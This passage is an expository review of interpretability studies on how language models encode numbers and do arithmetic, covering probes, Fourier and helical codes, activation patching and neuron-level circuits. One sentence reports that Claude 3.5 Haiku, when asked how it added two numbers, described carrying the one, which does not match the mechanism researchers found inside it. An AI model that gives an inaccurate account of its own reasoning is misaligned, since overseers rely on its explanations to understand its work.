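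The test rows are essential because, with 4,096 numbers in each row and only 1,000 rows, weighted sums can normally reproduce any labels on the rows used for fitting, even random ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this problem with activations. A linear probe fitted the sizes of 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer represented size best.

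Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. They propose also training the probe on a control task, in which every input has a random label, and subtracting its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. If the difference is small, the probe may have memorised the answers.

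Testing a probe on random labels can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels for words, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was highly selective. A vector that identifies a word makes any label attached to that word recoverable, so a high score on random labels doesn't have to come from the probe alone. For numbers, a stricter check is to test the probe on numbers absent from its training data, because a random label for 371 gives no clue to the label for 372.

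Even a probe that passes every check may read information the model does not use. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition problems to Llama 2 and Mistral, and could read the first number from the activations at every later position in the text. They then replaced activations in Mistral with those from a run on a different number. This changed the answer when they did it at the number's digits in early layers, or at the last token in late layers. It had almost no effect at the other positions, so the model did not seem to use the value that could be read there.

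### Reading values from the embedding table

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, probed only the rows of the embedding table. Each number has just one row, so the probe has to name numbers it has never seen. Their most successful probe uses a trained matrix A to reduce the row x to 100 numbers. For every candidate n from 0 to 999, it also takes a fixed list s(n) of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies, which a second trained matrix C converts to 100 numbers. The score of each candidate is

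score(n) = (C s(n)) · (A x),

and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Because s(n) comes from a formula, the probe has a pattern ready for 372 even if 372 was not in its training set.

The researchers divided the rows into twenty parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other nineteen. Accuracy was close to perfect for almost all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. The sinusoidal probe consistently did better than a single weighted sum, the exponential of a weighted sum, and a version that used binary digits instead of waves. Accuracy was zero on random vectors and on rows shuffled among the numbers.

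For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, one such reading takes about half a million multiplications, while running the model on one token takes about eight billion. The value of a number token is therefore explicit in the weights for an analyst who has the probe. It is explicit only in a modest sense, because anyone who knows which row to read already knows the number.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its rows show little of the wave pattern and the probe did badly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong, so its layers evidently use information in those rows that this probe cannot read.

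In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only the rows for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four rows until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate then fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. This suggests that the model uses the pattern the probe found, though four tokens are a very small sample. They also report that 39 per cent of the smallest OLMo 2 model's addition errors involved a number that the probe misread. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the model's correct additions also involved such a number.

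### Linear or logarithmic size

Studies of activations appear to disagree about how models represent the size of a number. Zhu and colleagues call the representation linear, but their probe, a weighted sum of activations, predicted log₂ of the number, not the number itself. Equal steps along the direction they found therefore correspond to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is the same size as the step from 100 to 1,000.

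The probe reached a high R² at every layer, but a high R² was easy to reach on this data. The numbers had between two and ten digits. If the numbers of each length were evenly spread, knowing only how many digits a number had would be enough for an R² of 0.99. In the first layer, the probe's readings fell into bands by length. The probe read the real numbers better than random control numbers of the same length, so the activations contain more than the length. But at every layer, fewer than half of the readings came within 1 per cent of the right value, and a more powerful probe with an MLP layer had no clear advantage.

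AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, recorded activations at an equals sign, just before the model had to repeat a number. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most without using the numbers. They then measured the spacing between groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. Their index is 1 for logarithmic spacing and 10 for even spacing. Six models scored between 0.54 and 1.33.

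A second method, partial least squares, uses the known numbers to choose the direction. With this method, five of the models scored between 1.15 and 4.65, and Mistral scored about 15 with a wide margin of error. The apparent spacing therefore depends heavily on how the analyst chooses the direction. Text length may also matter. In Pythia and Mistral, PCA ordered random letter strings almost as well as numbers, perhaps because the later strings were longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, PCA ordered the numbers poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

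Cacioli argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible, suggesting that linear probes can still work because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in ordinary sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In the later half of the layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the difference between the numbers' logarithms always predicted these distances better than the difference between the numbers themselves. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic difference explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation, while the ordinary difference explained 14 to 32 per cent. A logarithmic scale also fits Weber's law in psychology, which holds that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging.

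The conclusion seems right, but there was less to reconcile than the paper implies. It says Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, but their probe was fitted to logarithms. The distances also don't rule out a code for separate digits. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the logarithmic fit was poor, and it never was. Sixteen of the 26 numbers end in 0, so a pattern in the last digit would hardly have shown up anyway.

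Cacioli also pushed the activations along a direction for size while the models compared quantities. In layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was barely larger than that of a random direction. The later layers may still use size in a way that a push in one direction doesn't affect.

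### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with errors made by Llama 3 8B. When the model adds seven numbers incorrectly, its answer is usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented the total as a single magnitude, its answer should more often be off by one or two.

Their probes read activations at the last token of a number below 2,000. For each digit, a trained matrix maps the activation to a point on a plane, and the angle of that point gives the digit, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral.

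A probe that read the whole number from a single circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time, but the comparison is hardly fair, because its angle had to be accurate to 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a base-10 digit. The results for other bases are better evidence that the models use base 10. Base 11 also needs four digits for numbers up to 2,000 and tolerates almost as large an error in the angle, yet accuracy in bases other than 10 was usually no higher than 20 per cent. Base 5 did somewhat better.

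To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. This is far better than replacing the number at random, but other parts of the activation must also affect the answer.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at recovering a model's answers to three-digit problems, although other probes worked well on the same activations. One of these, a logistic probe, also uses weighted sums, but computes a separate sum for each of the ten digits.

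The digit circles may not be separate from the waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found in the embedding table. The number 372 belongs seven-tenths of the way round Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, and 72 hundredths of the way round a smooth circle of period 100. For any number, the two angles differ by at most about 32 degrees. Turning the smooth circle by 16 degrees halves the largest difference, which brings it within the probe's 18-degree tolerance. A probe for separate digits would therefore also succeed on smooth waves if there was little noise.

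### Waves from layer to layer

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues first compared the embedding rows of eight models in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025). The similarities between number rows were more consistent across models than the similarities between rows for other tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, so the figure has no special meaning.

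They then probed activations with a stricter probe. Kadlčík's probe can mix many waves and so imitate other patterns. In the new probe, each element has to follow a single sine wave, and training adjusts the wave's frequency, height and starting point. They took activations from numbers in ordinary text, including times, measurements and quantities in recipes, and tested the probes on numbers they had not been trained on. Across six models, the sinusoidal probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in most cases. Most of the results below 80 per cent came from the first and last layers. None of these models had more than 30 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether OLMo 2 32B develops the pattern in its activations.

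In the one-billion-parameter Llama, a probe fitted to one layer also worked on most of the others, again except for the first and last. One would expect such a shared format if later layers have to decode what earlier layers write.

Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Zhu and colleagues, as well as Levy and Geva, used artificial prompts, so their findings may apply less well to ordinary text.

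The results also depend on the tool. For a number made of several tokens, the new probe recovered the previous token from the activation at the last one with 99 per cent accuracy, though accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, could recover number tokens no more than two steps back, and then only half the time. The new probe also made a consistent error when Štefánik and colleagues applied it to the days of the week. It always misread the first item in the list, which was Monday in the normal order and Sunday when they reversed it.

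The Fourier waves that are easy to see in a model's activations don't always account for how the model uses a number. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found a set of directions in which swapping activations between two sums also swapped the answers. The eleven directions that best matched Fourier waves accounted for 84 per cent of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma 4 12B.

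### Peaks that a probe cannot read

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, returned to the embedding table and asked whether a visible wave in the rows means that a linear probe can read the corresponding digit. They take the rows e(0) to e(999) in order and compute, for each period T,

F(T) = (1/√1000) × (e(0) + e(1)ω + e(2)ω² + … + e(999)ω⁹⁹⁹), where ω = exp(−2πi/T).

Here i is the square root of −1, and multiplying by ω rotates a row's contribution by 1/T of a circle. The contributions add up if the rows contain a pattern that repeats every T numbers, and mostly cancel otherwise. The squared length of F(T) is the power at period T.

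The power peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including non-transformer models and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. Writers favour round numbers, so numbers ending in 0 or 5 are more common. A model could acquire the peaks just by treating common tokens differently from rare ones.

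To see what a peak guarantees, sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. For T = 10, each class contains the numbers with one particular last digit. If μᵣ is the average row of class r and μ is the average of all N rows, then

power at period T and its harmonics = N × the average of |μᵣ − μ|² over the classes.

If this power is zero, the class averages coincide and a linear probe cannot fully separate the classes. Fu and colleagues make the stronger claim that no linear probe can beat chance, but their proof covers only probes that rely on the averages. The circle of period 10 has no power at period 2, but the best line through it classifies six of the ten digits correctly as odd or even.

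A peak is not sufficient, either. In their example, every row is a single number,

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 372 gets 11.11, and every number ending in 2 lies between 10 and 13. The numbers form ten separate clusters, one for each last digit, so a linear probe can read the last digit almost perfectly. With B = 31, 372 gets 1,157, which puts it between 368 (1,156) and 369 (1,161). The averages for the ten last digits are as far apart as before, and the peak at period 10 remains. But a linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, and any long stretch contains all ten last digits in nearly equal numbers. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

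In rows with many elements, a probe can look for a direction v in which the classes are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. It wants to maximise

(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v),

where S_B describes the variation between class averages and S_W the variation within classes. The power at period T determines only the total variation between averages over all directions. If that variation lies in directions where the rows also differ greatly for other reasons, the wave is visible in the spectrum, but the classes overlap.

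### Which networks learn readable digits

Fu and colleagues trained several networks, mostly of about 300 million parameters, on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text. They measured how well a linear probe could read remainders from the embedding rows, using rows left out of the probe's training. Their score is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 (or 100 per cent) for perfect reading. The transformer scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10, which correspond to accuracies of 98 and 87 per cent. A Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, stayed at chance for every period.

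The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller. Reducing its depth from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections like those in a transformer raised its kappa to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The problem therefore seems to lie in the network's design rather than in the text.

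The probe's chance-level accuracy on last digits shows only that no rule learned from some rows carried over to the others. The LSTM may still have been able to tell last digits apart. Its rows had 1,024 elements, and its later layers were trained on all thousand number tokens, so they could have learned each row separately, as in a lookup table.

The transformer scored only 63.5 at period 5, an accuracy of 71 per cent, although a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. Reading the last digit first and then working out the remainder would be right at least 87 per cent of the time. A probe for period 5 has to give 2 and 7 the same label in a single step, which is harder if their rows are far apart.

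The researchers then changed the training text, or how much of it the transformer could see at once. Every version produced nearly the same Fourier peaks, but kappa at period 10 varied greatly:

| Change in training | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
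| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random by frequency | Chance |

Random replacement preserved how often each number occurred but removed its connection to the surrounding words and numbers. A model trained on this text still learned the peaks, but a probe could not read the last digit well from its rows. For that, the model needed both kinds of context. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of these models on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers.

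The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also mattered, but its effect varied by design. The transformer reached a kappa of 85 at period 10 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW. AdamW was slightly better for Mamba-2, another recurrent design.

Published models trained on far more text do better. In the embedding rows of eight of them, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, kappa was at least 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Most were near chance at period 7, though DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored 84. Seven of these models were also tested on middle-layer activations at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Their kappas were 88 to 99 for the remainder after division by 1,000, but all were close to chance for the remainder after division by 7.

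### What addition adds

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into groups of three. Each group of the answer then satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the corresponding groups in the two numbers and the carry is 0 or 1. The model has to work with remainders, and because it used the same table for input and output, this also shaped the embedding rows. Both optimisers produced the peaks, and probes read remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

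In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and the model never had to wrap round. The frequencies of the peaks varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and kappa stayed near chance. Even so, one run learned to add pairs it had not seen in training. As with OLMo 2 32B, a network could calculate with rows that this kind of probe couldn't read.

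The tokeniser also determined whether remainders were readable when the task was the same. On six-digit addition, they were readable when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most whole numbers a single token.

The base of the numerals mattered too. With base 15, the probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but with base 16 they did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the bases' factors. A remainder after division by 15 splits into independent remainders for 3 and 5, just as one for 10 splits into remainders for 2 and 5, but one for 16 = 2⁴ cannot be split this way. This explanation fits the three bases they tried, but three cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

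### Number codes built in by design

Engineers can also choose the code themselves, using a formula to turn each number into a vector that they give to the model. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) lists nine requirements for such a code. Every number should take one token and have exactly one code. The codes should reflect order and distance, cover a wide range, and change smoothly with the number. They should also survive normalisation, low-precision arithmetic and noise, and allow the network to learn arithmetic.

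The simplest design, xVal, represents a number by multiplying one trained vector by it. This is the single-magnitude code. Its weakness is that a transformer's normalisation layers rescale vectors to a standard size, which interferes with a value stored in a vector's length. To limit this interference, xVal has to scale all numbers into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves little precision when the numbers vary widely.

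FoNE represents each number as positions on circles whose periods are powers of ten. The resulting vector always has the same length, so normalisation does no harm. Adding a number rotates these positions. On the circle of period 10, for example, 2 is at 72 degrees and 5 is at 180, and adding the angles gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. As with the remainders in the grid-cell code, no carrying is necessary. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network would in effect have to decode the digits, multiply them, carry, and encode the result. Taking logarithms first makes multiplication easy but addition hard.

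*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses an encoder that combines circles, a term for the logarithm of the number's size, and a term for its sign. Trained models may represent numbers in a similar way, since probes find both waves and logarithmic size in their activations.

Kreitner and colleagues' own design, BitTokens, copies the standard 64-bit format that computers use for fractions and very large numbers. The format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. Each bit sets one element of the vector to −1 or 1, so an analyst can read any bit directly. The code is not smooth, because neighbouring numbers can differ in every bit, as 7 (0111 in binary) and 8 (1000) do.

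In small GPT-2-style models trained on both text and arithmetic, BitTokens still did best, with almost perfect results on comparison, addition, multiplication and division. Models using FoNE learned addition but had trouble with multiplication and division, as FoNE's structure would suggest, and those using xVal did poorly on everything. No encoding made standard deviations or powers easy to compute. Ordinary digit tokens beat all the single-token encodings on averages, probably because the model could do part of the calculation as it produced each digit.

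## How language models calculate: evidence from interventions

Llama 3.1 8B has embedding rows for 36, 59 and 95, and a probe can read the number from each row. When the model completes "36+59=" with 95, its other weights must get from the first two numbers to the third. They could store a table of sums with an entry for 36 and 59, a collection of narrow rules, or a transformation that works on any two numbers encoded in the right way. Probes can't show which of these the model uses, because they only read vectors. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and check whether the answer changes as one of these accounts predicts.

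### Replacing one activation

The standard experiment is activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used a version with four steps. With 36 + 59 and 21 + 59 as the two sums, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "36+59=" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "21+59=" and record the score for 95, which should be low because the right answer is 80.
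3. Run it on "21+59=" again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, for instance the residual stream at the first number after layer 5. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Subtract the score for 95 in step 2 from the score in step 3.

A large rise means that the saved activation carried the information the later layers needed to distinguish 36 from 21. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums that the model could do.

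Replacing a whole vector doesn't show which parts of it mattered. Replacing only some of its directions, or inserting a vector built from a formula, is more informative. If the built vector raises the score as much as the real one, the formula has captured what the later layers use. Ablation, a cruder method, sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs and counts how many answers go wrong.

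### Adding by rotation

The idea that a transformer might add by rotating around a circle comes from work on a much smaller network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112. They concluded that it placed the numbers on circles and added two numbers by adding their angles. When they removed the main Fourier frequencies from the network, its performance fell, so the network was using them. Fu and colleagues count this paper among those that infer too much from peaks in a Fourier spectrum, but its conclusion also rests on this intervention.

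The network has the coordinates of each point, not its angle. If the two numbers are at angles α and β, the coordinates of their sum are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For example, we can add 7 and 8 on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The 7 is at 210 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, −0.5), and the 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866). The first formula gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 7 + 8 = 12 + 3.

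The same four multiplications work for every pair of numbers, whereas a table for modulus 113 would need 12,769 entries. The network still has to turn the resulting point into an answer. If a candidate answer is at angle γ, its score can be

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ,

which is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. The final matrix therefore only has to store the position of each candidate. On the clock, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 are close behind with 0.87. It helps to add a second circle on which each hour takes up 150 degrees. Over both circles, 3 scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, score 1.

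The products in these formulas are difficult because a weight matrix multiplies activations by fixed numbers, not by each other. An ordinary MLP layer can only approximate a product with its nonlinear function. Llama has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two columns of incoming weights, k and u, and its activation is g(x · k) × (x · u). Llama's g satisfies g(z) − g(−z) = z, so two neurons with the same u but opposite k and opposite output rows produce the exact product (x · k)(x · u). Three products are enough for one circle. Two of them, cos α cos β and sin α sin β, give cos(α + β), and subtracting both from the third, (cos α + sin α)(cos β + sin β), gives sin(α + β). Leaving normalisation aside, six neurons could therefore add any two numbers on that circle.

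Training may produce a different method. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention one, nicknamed Pizza, that some one-layer networks learn for the same task. They also concede that neither they nor Nanda and colleagues could isolate the step that applies the formulas.

### A helix in general language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same method in three language models trained on ordinary text, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models added numbers from 0 to 99. The proposed code for a number a is

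helix(a) = C × (a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100).

The matrix C, fitted to the activations, turns these nine quantities into a full-length vector. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, hence the name.

In GPT-J, inserting the real activation at the first number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. A vector built from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much, while one built from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, but one fitted to four-fifths of the numbers in their true order still worked on the rest. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helical code when it adds. The code was less complete for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the helix achieved 66 per cent of the full effect and nine directions chosen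 by PCA did better.

The same formula, applied to a + b, described the activations at the equals sign well. GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes of the two numbers to the equals sign. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the code of the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. When the researchers fixed all but 1 per cent of the neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the problems.

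They also tested why a model would use circles rather than a single magnitude. The early activations for 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. As with the single-magnitude code for 0 to 999, a small error can give the wrong number. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, by contrast, it was off by exactly 10 in 74 per cent of cases, as one would expect if the circle of period 10 were right and the rough size wrong.

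These experiments show that the model encodes the two numbers and their sum, but they don't show that a rotation produces the sum. A table with an entry for each of the 10,000 addition problems could also write the code of the answer and pass the same tests. Such a table would fit in the model. There are 199 possible answers, so even an arbitrary table would contain about 76,000 bits, which 38,000 weights could hold at 2 bits each. The fit was also weaker at the equals sign in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its gated MLP layers allow a modified method.

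### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. In the first, a feature that responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activates another for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, the method taught in school, so its explanation is not reliable evidence of how it calculates.

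On this account, the weights do store a table, but a very small one. A table of last digits needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, instead of 10,000. The model also uses it where no plus sign appears. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helps to predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The number 1959 isn't in the citation, so it must come from something the model learned about the journal.

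However, the features belong to a replacement for Claude's MLP layers, not to Claude's own neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Anthropic describes training this more interpretable component to approximate the layers. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools themselves may produce some of what it finds. Claude could therefore be doing something different where the replacement uses a lookup table. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that sparse autoencoders, a related tool, break a continuous curve into many small features that seem unrelated. If the same happened here, ten points on a circle would appear as ten separate digits, and a rotation would appear to be a lookup table.

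### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew what looks like the opposite conclusion from some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the last sixteen layers were enough to answer correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can recognise. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for instance, a neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, and 158 gets the highest score from their combined effect, though no single neuron identifies it.

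The researchers listed such rules and compared each one with the problems that most strongly activated each neuron. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap was more than 60 per cent, and 91 per cent of the important neurons matched at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons assigned to a rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

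In the MLP formula, each neuron's incoming weights store the condition of a rule and its output row stores the answers that the rule supports. Nikankin and colleagues place this "bag of heuristics" between memorising sums and learning a general method. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 2 fits the rule "the answer ends in 2", but it could equally be part of a circle of period 10. The researchers classified the neurons one at a time, so their labels do not show whether the neurons form a loose collection or a system, which depends on how they work together.

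### August plus six

The clearest evidence of such a system comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire. When asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle with twelve places, but it doesn't seem to find the answer by going halfway round.

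The researchers trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then replaced only the part of the activation that lies along these directions:

new h = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh).

Here h is the activation for the original question, h′ is the activation for another question, and the columns of R are the directions, at most 16 out of 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the original question is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". Replacing April with October should change the answer to December. The replacement worked 93 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, success fell by about 80 percentage points, and it became possible to replace the answer itself. The layer therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number of months.

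Feucht and colleagues then moved activations between tasks. When they moved the result from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model wrote 14. More than 60 per cent of such transfers from month questions gave the expected sum, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model wrote them as different numbers. In the other direction, when they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". Transfers from addition worked at least 40 per cent of the time across months, weekdays and hours.

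Some of the model's mistakes also support this account. It answered every question correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55 per cent when the count passed December. Passing December should make no difference if the model counts around a circle of months. Among the month questions it got wrong, 63 per cent of transfers still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

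To find the neurons responsible, the researchers also selected those in layer 18 whose output rows point largely in the directions that carry the sum. They found 28, or 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with all neurons working, with only these 28 working in the layer's MLP, and with these 28 switched off. For weekdays, months and hours, it covers questions that count forward by at most one full cycle.

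| Task | All neurons | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

Without these 28 neurons, the model still gets a quarter of the sums and half of the hours right, so other neurons must be able to do part of the calculation. With only these 28, most of the extra errors in addition came from large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

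The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own circle. When the model calculates four hours after 18:00, the output rows of the period-5 neurons, each multiplied by its activation, add up to an arrow that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Switching off these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which explains why a model with a circle of period 100 would also keep one of period 2.

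One of the period-5 neurons looks like a table entry. Its gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its other input is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. But a wave of period 5 that peaks at multiples of 5 would look much the same, and multiplying two waves is a step towards adding their angles:

cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β).

The first term depends on the sum, as the answer requires. The second depends on the difference, so other neurons have to cancel it. Llama has only six period-5 neurons among the 28, too few to store a separate entry for each of the 25 pairs of remainders. This suggests a shared transformation rather than a table, but Feucht and colleagues do not derive the exact formula that the neurons compute. They suggest only that the gating may help combine the two inputs.

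The 28 neurons can add a number whether it came from a digit, a clock time or a month name. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore calls them part of a general-purpose addition module. That description goes a little beyond the evidence. The study tested only forward addition in one model and did not examine how the model turns 14 into February. It is also unclear how the model numbers the weekdays, since one experiment worked best with Monday as 5 and another with Saturday as 0. When the researchers tried to set the answer by moving all the circles to a chosen sum, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. This usually worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". Goodfire accepts that this leaves the account incomplete.

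### Whether the accounts can all be true

A single model could contain most of the mechanisms these studies describe. In Llama, layer 18 could combine two numbers on several circles, and neurons in later layers could each respond to some property of the result. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it could be responding to a sum or difference that earlier layers had already computed. Claude's two paths would also be consistent with representing numbers on circles, because circles with long periods give a number's rough size and those with short periods give its last digit, but nobody has tested this on Claude.

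The stronger versions of the accounts are incompatible. If the rules were independent and each only added support for certain answers, no part of the model would represent the sum 14 before it produced "February". The transfers between tasks show that some part does, at least for small sums in Llama 3.1 8B. But the helix paper's claim that models add by rotation doesn't exclude other methods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for several at once. A collection of rules is still a reasonable account of multiplication and division, since no one has found a comparable shared mechanism.

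The studies measured different things, so it is hard to say which account explains the most. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance, but that circuit includes entire MLP layers and a few attention heads, so the figure shows where the calculation happens without showing that rules perform it. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and kept about 75 per cent of the performance that the real inputs gave. The 86 per cent for addition in the table applies to one MLP, with every other layer working normally. Anthropic gives no overall figure for addition.

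All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer in a single step, so their error rates don't show what current models can do. Current models may also use different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Models that split numbers into single digits must either assemble each number before adding it this way or use a method closer to written addition.

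### From activations back to weights

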